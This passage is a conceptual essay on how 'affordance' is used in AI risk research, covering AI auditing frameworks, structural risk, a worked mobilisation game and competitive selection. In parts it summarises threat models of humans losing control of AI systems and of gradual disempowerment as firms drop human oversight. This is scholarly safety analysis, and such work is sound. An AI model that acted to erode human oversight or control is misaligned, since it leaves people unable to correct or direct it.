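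Nine months after the Playbook, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examined whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside a direct clash of great powers make an AI catastrophe more likely. One of their hypotheses is that governments under military pressure will give AI systems riskier affordances. They define affordances as "permissions and capabilities", which the Playbook had separated, and list access to important information, control over which actions to take, and integration as examples. Later they write "affordances/abilities".

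On this definition, "the army gave its AI system more affordances" could mean that a technician connected it to a database, that a commander let it act without approval, or that a supplier delivered a better model. Testing the hypothesis would require different records in each case. The confusion has little effect on Kempkey and colleagues' argument, because their examples all concern access or authority, and the argument reads the same without "capabilities" in the definition. It could matter more to a reader who combines their conclusions with the Playbook's, since both concern the affordances of AI systems and loss of control.

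### Which uses keep more of Gibson's definition?

The table compares the main works with the parts of Gibson's definition.

| Work | Who the agent is | Does the affordance depend on the agent's abilities? | Is it a possible action? | Is it independent of what the agent wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rystrøm and colleagues | Citizens, auditors, officials | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Fazelpour and Magnani | Readers and viewers | Yes | Yes, if imagining is an action | Partly |
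| Klenk | Users of generative AI | Yes | Yes, treating output as human | No, since it includes inclination |
| Coggins and colleagues | Company leaders and committees | Yes, if authority is an ability | Yes | Partly, since "encourages" can mean appeal |
| *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning* | Robots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sharkey and colleagues; Stix and colleagues | AI systems | No | No, it is a resource | Yes |
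| Kempkey and colleagues | AI systems | Abilities count as affordances | Sometimes | Yes |

Writers who ask what AI offers people generally keep more of the definition of affordance, because they say for whom something is possible. Their mistake is usually to require that an affordance also attract people to an action, when it only has to make the action possible. The auditing definition drops the agent's abilities and the action, and keeps a list of resources. Treating a machine as the agent doesn't explain these omissions, since the roboticists did that too and kept nearly all of the definition.

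Sharkey and colleagues have given "affordance" another sense, which makes the word ambiguous. They state that sense openly, so they have not stretched the concept. The new sense is clear enough to use, but the word is hardly needed to express it. "The system has internet access and an email account" conveys as much as "its available affordances include internet access and an email account."

The two senses can lead to opposite answers about whether a system's affordances have changed. Suppose the town council replaces its chatbot with a more capable model but leaves the email server and every setting alone. In the auditing sense, the chatbot's capabilities have grown but its affordances are the same. In Gibson's sense, the same server may now afford the chatbot new actions, such as negotiating with a supplier over several weeks. An official who reports that "we have added no affordances"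 would be right in the auditing sense and perhaps wrong in Gibson's. Sharkey and colleagues avoid this error by having auditors examine capabilities as well, so the people most likely to make it are those who borrow the term without the rest of the framework.

Even a careful list of what an AI system can act on leaves out some dangers. A contributor to an AI safety forum recommends analysing risks through the actions available to a system, but finds this more useful for direct risks, such as somebody using a coding agent in a cyberattack, than for indirect ones, such as a race between nations that ends in war. It is often unclear how any one system's actions would lead to the war, and there may be better ways to prevent it, such as international agreements. This reservation seems right, because a model on an isolated computer, with no network or tools, has almost no affordances in the auditing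 sense, but news of it could still lead a rival government to speed up its own programme. That government would be reacting to what the model might let its owners do, so an analysis of the race would have to treat the owners as the agents and the model as part of their surroundings.

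## Can the concept explain how a technology creates structural risk?

A structural risk arises when a technology changes people's environment and incentives, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Gibson's term "affordance" seems to suit this idea, because a technology that changes people's surroundings may well change what those surroundings afford them. The problems with the term can weaken an argument about structural risk only if the argument uses it, and most don't.

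### Who relies on the word?

In 2019, analysts usually sorted the risks from AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something unintended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last link in a causal chain. Without ever using the word "affordance", they wanted analysts also to ask how a technology shapes "the environment and incentives" in which people make decisions. They wrote that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow.

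Later writers have mostly kept to their terms. Contributors to an online forum defined structural factors as incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks into prior causes in society, prior causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops, and the abstract does not mention affordances. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without AI systems suddenly seizing power. They explain this by competitive pressure, incentives, and the spread of trouble from one of the three to the others, without using the concept of affordance.

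Of these texts, only the one by Kempkey and colleagues uses the word. They suggest three ways a smaller war could make people more likely to lose control of AI systems, and they call one of them "increased affordances". A state worn down by a long war may hand intelligence work, coordination and decisions to AI systems because it no longer has the staff. The affordances here are the AI system's access and authority. More affordances need not mean more risk, since Kempkey and colleagues add that the danger could be much smaller, or could even fall, if the systems help human decision-makers without replacing them and people can still intervene. They give formulas for how smaller wars might lead to great-power war or terrorism, but none for loss of control, because they think the evidence for it is too thin.

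The argument that a technology creates structural risk would lose almost nothing without the word "affordance." Whether the concept could improve the argument depends on which part needs improving.

### From a new possibility to a risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of Europe before the First World War. On a prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring about a war that few of them wanted. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

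| Step | The railway case | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The technology changes what people can do | A government can get its army to the frontier much sooner | An affordance claim that someone has checked |
| That changes what pays | Mobilising first brings a larger advantage, and mobilising late a larger loss | Estimates of gains and losses, including how they depend on rivals |
| That changes what most people do | Governments mobilise at the first sign that a rival might | Evidence about what governments believe, and a way of adding up their choices |
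| That changes the level of risk | War becomes more likely, or spreads further | A comparison with a similar crisis without railways |

An affordance claim in Gibson's sense supports only the top row. It can be true and well tested while everything below it is false. Suppose that we are certain of the new possibility, and that each later step has an even chance of following from the one before. The conclusion then has one chance in eight, and no further evidence about what the technology lets people do will raise it. (These odds are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any chain of this kind.)

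Zwetsloot and Dafoe list questions for analysts to ask about a technology, and few of them concern new possibilities. One that does is whether the technology produces capabilities that spread easily to more people. The others concern beliefs and payoffs: whether defensive and offensive moves become hard to tell apart, whether misunderstanding grows, whether people face new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, and whether competition starts to look winner-take-all.

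Aggregation, or adding up individual choices, is the link that writers most often leave out. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) examines organisations that use language models to help with hard decisions under uncertainty, such as planning national policy. An affordance claim here would be that a model lets an official produce a plausible forecast in minutes. Pilditch argues that the harm from mistaken forecasts doesn't grow in proportion to the number of officials who use them. When a problem is opaque, nobody notices the errors, so trust rises, people check less, and other organisations take widespread use as a reason to join in.

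Pilditch also includes the homogenisation of decisions in the trap. Homogenisation makes shared errors more likely. If ten ministries make their own forecasts and each is wrong one time in ten, independently, all ten will be wrong at once about one time in ten billion. If all ten take the same answer from a model that is also wrong one time in ten, they will all be wrong at once one time in ten. Each official has the same affordance in both cases, so describing what the model offers one official doesn't capture the difference.

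### Two governments and a railway

A simple game shows the difference between what a government can do and what it benefits from doing. Two governments are in a crisis, and each must either wait or mobilise without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below show how good each result is for one government, with higher numbers better. They are illustrative, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe give none.

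| | Early version: rival waits | Early version: rival mobilises | Later version: rival waits | Later version: rival mobilises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Mobilise** | 3 | 2 | 3.8 | 2 |

In the early version, peace is best for both governments, and each gets 4. If both mobilise, each gets 2. A government that mobilises alone gets 3, and the one it catches unprepared gets 1. In the later version, the railways have raised the 3 to 3.8 and lowered the 1 to 0.

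Neither government wants war in either version, because 4 is the highest number in the table. Waiting is a gamble on the rival, however. Let p be the probability that the rival waits. In the early version, waiting is better when

4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 0.5. A government should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In the later version, waiting is better when

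4p + 0(1 − p) > 3.8p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 2/2.2, or about 0.91. The government now has to be more than 91 per cent sure of its rival.

A government that puts the chance of its rival waiting at 80 per cent will wait in the early version, where waiting is worth 3.4 on average and mobilising 2.8. In the later version it will mobilise, because waiting is worth 3.2 and mobilising 3.44. If the rival reasons the same way, both mobilise and end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Neither government made a mistake with the railway or used it for something it wasn't meant for. The possible actions (wait or mobilise), the government's belief and its wishes are the same in both versions.

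An ecological psychologist could object that the actions are not really the same. "Mobilise" in the later version means reaching the frontier before the enemy can respond, which was impossible before the railways. Interlocking timetables may also have removed the option of calling up part of an army and then pausing, so that a government had to send everyone or no one. Described in this much detail, the railways did change what governments could do, and a historian who left that out could not explain why the payoffs changed.

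This is a fair objection, but it doesn't let the concept explain much more. "The railway affords a government reaching the frontier first" would also be true if the advantage were tiny. Suppose that the railway raised the reward for mobilising alone from 3 to 3.1 and changed nothing else. The government would then need to be about 53 per cent sure of its rival instead of 50, and few crises would turn out differently. The difference between 53 and 91 per cent depends entirely on how much the new action is worth, which can't be learned from a statement that the action is possible. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own estimates, which express confidence about the direction in which a risk will move but don't measure how far.

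In the game, raising only the reward for going first, from 3 to 3.8, moves the threshold to about 0.83, while lowering only the late government's payoff, from 1 to 0, moves it to about 0.67. So with these numbers, a treaty that reduced the advantage of a surprise start would do more good than one that protected the government caught unprepared.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk much as it was. This fits the game badly because, with only two governments, a change by one can greatly affect the risk. If one becomes patient and the other is sure of it, both will wait, even in the later version. The avalanche comparison works better when thousands of hikers cross the slope and restraining one of them achieves little. Even so, the railway makes patience harder to rely on, because a government is no longer reassured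 by thinking that the other will probably wait.

### What the concept can add

The best reason to use the concept in these arguments is that it makes writers specify for whom something has changed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. Better data processing might let some states track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. "AI makes submarines visible" omits the most important fact, that only a state with suitable sensors could find them. A state without such sensors gains nothing, may feel more exposed, and might escalate first out of fear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording ("certain states") already makes this point, but a writer who thinks in terms of affordances is less likely to forget it.

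The concept also suits some of the harms that structural arguments predict. Kulveit and colleagues consider people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They expect unions to lose leverage as employers find AI systems to do the work. In Gibson's terms, workers could still walk out of a factory, but walking out would no longer let them stop production, and the owner could keep it going during a strike. A description of the technology's features, or of average incomes, could miss this loss, since Kulveit and colleagues think people might lose influence while growing richer. The concept describes this result well, but Kulveit and colleagues attribute it to competition, in which firms that keep close human oversight do worse than firms that don't.

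A second defence, which sociologists had already made, is that the concept avoids technological determinism. If a technology only makes actions possible, people can decline to take them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accuses Kulveit and colleagues, among others, of determinism. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people decide whether to walk through. On this account, people can choose both whether to invent a technology and whether to adopt it.

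Jedlička complains that these scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse and none that counteracts it, so that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. Their answer, which may be wrong, is that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. Jedlička is more justified in asking for named social mechanisms, such as protest movements or institutions that lock in early choices. The image of the door doesn't supply any. It illustrates that people choose, but the hard part is to explain why so many of them choose the same thing when most would prefer another result.

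The railway game also avoids determinism without using the concept of affordance. In both versions of the game, two governments will wait if each is certain that the other will wait, and will mobilise if each is certain that the other will mobilise. The railway makes mutual waiting harder to sustain without making mobilisation inevitable.

### Can degrees of affordance replace incentives?

A third defence is that affordances come in degrees, so a claim about them could cover what people are likely to do as well as what they can do. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, proposes two ways of grading them. One is by how meaningful they are to a person. A forest path affords walking for everyone, but for one walker it is just a way out and for another it is the way home. The other is by "force", which runs from inviting to demanding. A handgun and an AK-47 both afford killing, but Tollon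 thinks the rifle demands it more strongly because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible. Like Gibson, he separates whether an action is possible from how strongly a person is drawn to it.

Tollon's best evidence concerns pensions. When Britain began to enrol workers in pension schemes automatically and let them opt out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37 per cent, on his figures. Workers could join a scheme or stay out of one both before and after the change, so their possible actions hardly differed, yet many ended up doing something else. This is a real example of the effect that the railway game illustrates with invented numbers, and it supports Tollon's view that a list of possible actions alone doesn't explain what people do.

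Tollon's example of the guns is weaker. He argues elsewhere in the paper that designers' intentions are a poor guide to the values an object embodies, partly because two designers can make the same object for different purposes. But he ranks the guns largely by what their designers meant them for. To measure force without relying on intentions, a researcher would need evidence of behaviour, such as whether people who carry the rifle are quicker to shoot than people who carry the handgun in the same circumstances.

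De Boer gives a different account of why people favour some uses of an object over others, attributing this to the norms of a setting as well as to the object's shape. People could hold a fencing match on a dining table, but in a university office they nearly always put a laptop on it. He borrows the example of a speed bump, which slows drivers down only because laws and customs stop them from getting out and removing it. Railways are similar. To mobilise millions of men, a government needed timetables, reservists who obeyed the call, and officers who knew the plan, as well as track and engines. A claim that a technology affords something to a state therefore has to include the institutions that make the action possible.

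De Boer criticises Tollon for placing the pull of an action partly in the object and partly in the person's private concerns, when it arises between people and particular settings. He also concludes that the settled practices around a technology limit how disruptive it can be. That conclusion would be a useful check on structural arguments that assume everyone will adopt whatever is possible, but it works best where practices are stable, and structural risk concerns cases where competition weakens them. De Boer's own evidence includes students who browse websites during lectures although classroom norms are still in place. They know that browsing harms their learning, and they don't feel that they have chosen to do it.

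Both proposals also base the explanation on one person's relation to an object or a setting. In the railway game, a government mobilises because of what it thinks another government will do. A government with no rivals would not send an army to the frontier, however strongly the railway "demands" use. One could legitimately cite Gibson's remark that behaviour affords behaviour and treat the rival as part of the surroundings, but something other than affordance would still have to explain how the government estimates what the rival will do and how bad it would be to be wrong.

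Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a test case, a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who might close their unit.

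An affordance analysis would correctly identify that the system let engineers disable the brake. This suggests a remedy, since a brake that nobody could disable would have prevented this crash. The two approaches differ on whether that remedy is enough. If the engineers were under pressure to make the car look smooth, they might have found another way, such as raising the threshold at which the car reacts to an obstacle. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want regulation and legal liability that change what is profitable for a company. Removing dangerous actions may be enough if there are only a few, but if there are many, removing them one at a time is slow and changing the incentives is more promising.

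### Risk without a new possibility

Wood and Arpke-Wales (2025), criminologists who study digital technology, raise a broader objection in *Affordances*, a chapter for readers in their field. They think the concept is valuable and helps to avoid determinism, but warn that we learn "little—and sometimes nothing" from a technology's affordances about how it shapes people's perceptions and subtly influences their behaviour, for instance through recommendations. They argue that because the concept starts from what people can do with a technology, it can shut out the question of what the technology does to people.

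They point out that some technologies do harm without anyone using them. Lead from water pipes and old paint can damage children's brains in ways that may make them more prone to violence, and this harm doesn't depend on what the pipes let people do. A follower of Gibson could answer that he counted poisoning among the things substances afford, so lead in water affords harm to a child who drinks it. That answer preserves the definition but doesn't explain a rise in violence, because the explanation also has to include how lead affects the brain and how many children grew up with such pipes.

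Wood and Arpke-Wales say the same of harms on a larger scale. A post spreads across a social network because people can share it, but no single user sets out to make it spread, and its path depends on millions of separate decisions. They conclude that structural and systemic harms involve affordances but "cannot be explained solely" by them. A defender of the concept can accept this wording, since few people claim that affordances explain everything. The warning about perception is a stronger objection to using the concept here.

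In Gibson's sense, an affordance exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and a false belief about what is possible doesn't create one. Structural risk depends heavily on beliefs, true or false. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war because the *fear* of insecure weapons would press states to escalate. A state that wrongly believes its submarines can be found has the same reason to act early as one that believes it correctly. In the railway game, the government also chose according to its estimate of its rival, and that estimate could be badly mistaken.

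Some of these effects can begin before the technology exists. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop spending on skills that they expect machines to replace. Fewer people then have the skills, which makes the replacement more likely. Jedlička bases a thesis on effects of this kind, using "social singularity" for a break in social life that comes from expecting a technological threshold, whether or not anyone reaches it. Similarly, a run can make a sound bank fail because its customers believe that it will. An eighteen-year-old may decide against training as a translator because of what she expects machines to let employers do in ten years, even though no new action has yet become possible for anyone.

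Norman's "perceived affordance" would fit such cases better than Gibson's concept. The claim that rivals believe a system lets its owner launch a crippling attack can be checked against intelligence reports, speeches and military budgets. Checking whether the system really does let its owner do this requires testing it. Both claims can matter to the same crisis, and "AI affords a first strike" could mean either.

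### Selection by competition

In a 2015 paper, four years before his article with Zwetsloot, Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could support much of the argument on its own, which he called military-economic adaptationism. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while.

A technology can create structural risk through selection. Suppose several states adopt a new weapon in different ways. One reorganises its army around it, another buys a few for parades, and a third bans it. If reorganising wins wars, the other two will eventually copy the winner, submit to it or disappear. After enough wars, most surviving states have reorganised their armies, although nobody decided that they all should. In a later study of states, also quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, MacInnes and colleagues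 write that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The same reasoning applies to firms, with bankruptcy in place of conquest.

This mechanism covers the steps that an affordance claim leaves open. Competition determines which choices bring an advantage, and selection turns scattered choices into a common pattern. The explanation holds even if nobody perceives an opportunity or feels invited to take it. A state that reorganised its army by accident would prosper as much as one that did so deliberately. The theory does presuppose that someone could reorganise, so it implies an affordance, but naming that affordance adds nothing to the explanation.

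Dafoe also offered a way to settle part of the debate over determinism, by arguing that whether it is correct depends partly on the scale. Historians who study events up close correctly find inventors, officials and users who could have acted differently. Over a century and across many competing states, those choices may make little difference, because states that chose the weaker option had to change course or lost. Affordances naturally suit the close view because they concern a particular person and a particular action, so it is unsurprising that they explain little about the long run.

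The theory has weaknesses that an advocate of affordances could exploit. It can become circular if the only evidence that a way of organising was effective is that its users survived. Avoiding this requires independent evidence that the reorganised army could move faster or hold more ground, which a checked affordance claim can provide. Selection also weakens when competition does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases where rivals agreed to limit what they did with a technology, at least for a time. Selection among states takes many rounds, whereas a few companies racing to build powerful AI may get only one. The railway game is the better model for a single crisis because it covers what a government would do at that moment and doesn't depend on the losers being eliminated.

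### What an affordance claim would have to specify

An affordance claim can still support the first step of a structural argument if it is specific enough to check. Warren could test his claim about stairs because he had a ratio and a model of climbing. Claims about states and companies will seldom be as exact, but they can include the same kinds of information. Suppose a writer starts with "AI affords states tracking submarines". The precise version below is invented.

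| What to specify | Precise version | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A navy with undersea sensors and trained analysts | Readers will assume that every state gains |
| Action | Following a rival's missile submarine for a whole patrol | Spotting a submarine once may pass for being able to destroy a fleet |
| Comparison | The same navy and sensors with the previous software | AI gets the credit for better sensors |
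| Degree | Nine patrols in ten, up from two in ten | A trivial gain looks the same as a decisive one |
| Evidence | Exercises in which the navy hunts its own submarines | The claim rests on what the navy's suppliers promise |

Coggins and colleagues follow Davis and Chouinard in defining affordances as "the dynamic link between subjects and objects within sociotechnical systems". This definition doesn't require an analyst to specify whose options are being examined, but they did so in their study of OpenAI's safety policy. They named three parties, chosen because the policy makes them the main decision-makers, which lets a reader check each finding against the policy's text. To go further, they would have needed a comparison, for example with the previous version of the policy or with a company that had none.

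Writers on structural risk most need, and most often leave out, a comparison with what a state could do before it had the technology, because a structural argument is about change. If a navy could already follow nine patrols in ten before it bought any AI, its ability is alarming, but AI didn't create the danger. The size of the change matters too, as the railway game shows. A small change in what a state can do may leave its rival's best choice the same, and a larger one may reverse it, so saying that a technology lets a state do "more" is too vague to show that a crisis has become more dangerous.

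Outside researchers could seldom check the claim, because a navy that ran the exercises would keep the results secret. Its rival couldn't check it either, and would have to guess how safe its own submarines were. In a crisis the rival would act on that guess. If it believed the navy could find its submarines on nine patrols in ten, a true figure of two would not reduce the danger.
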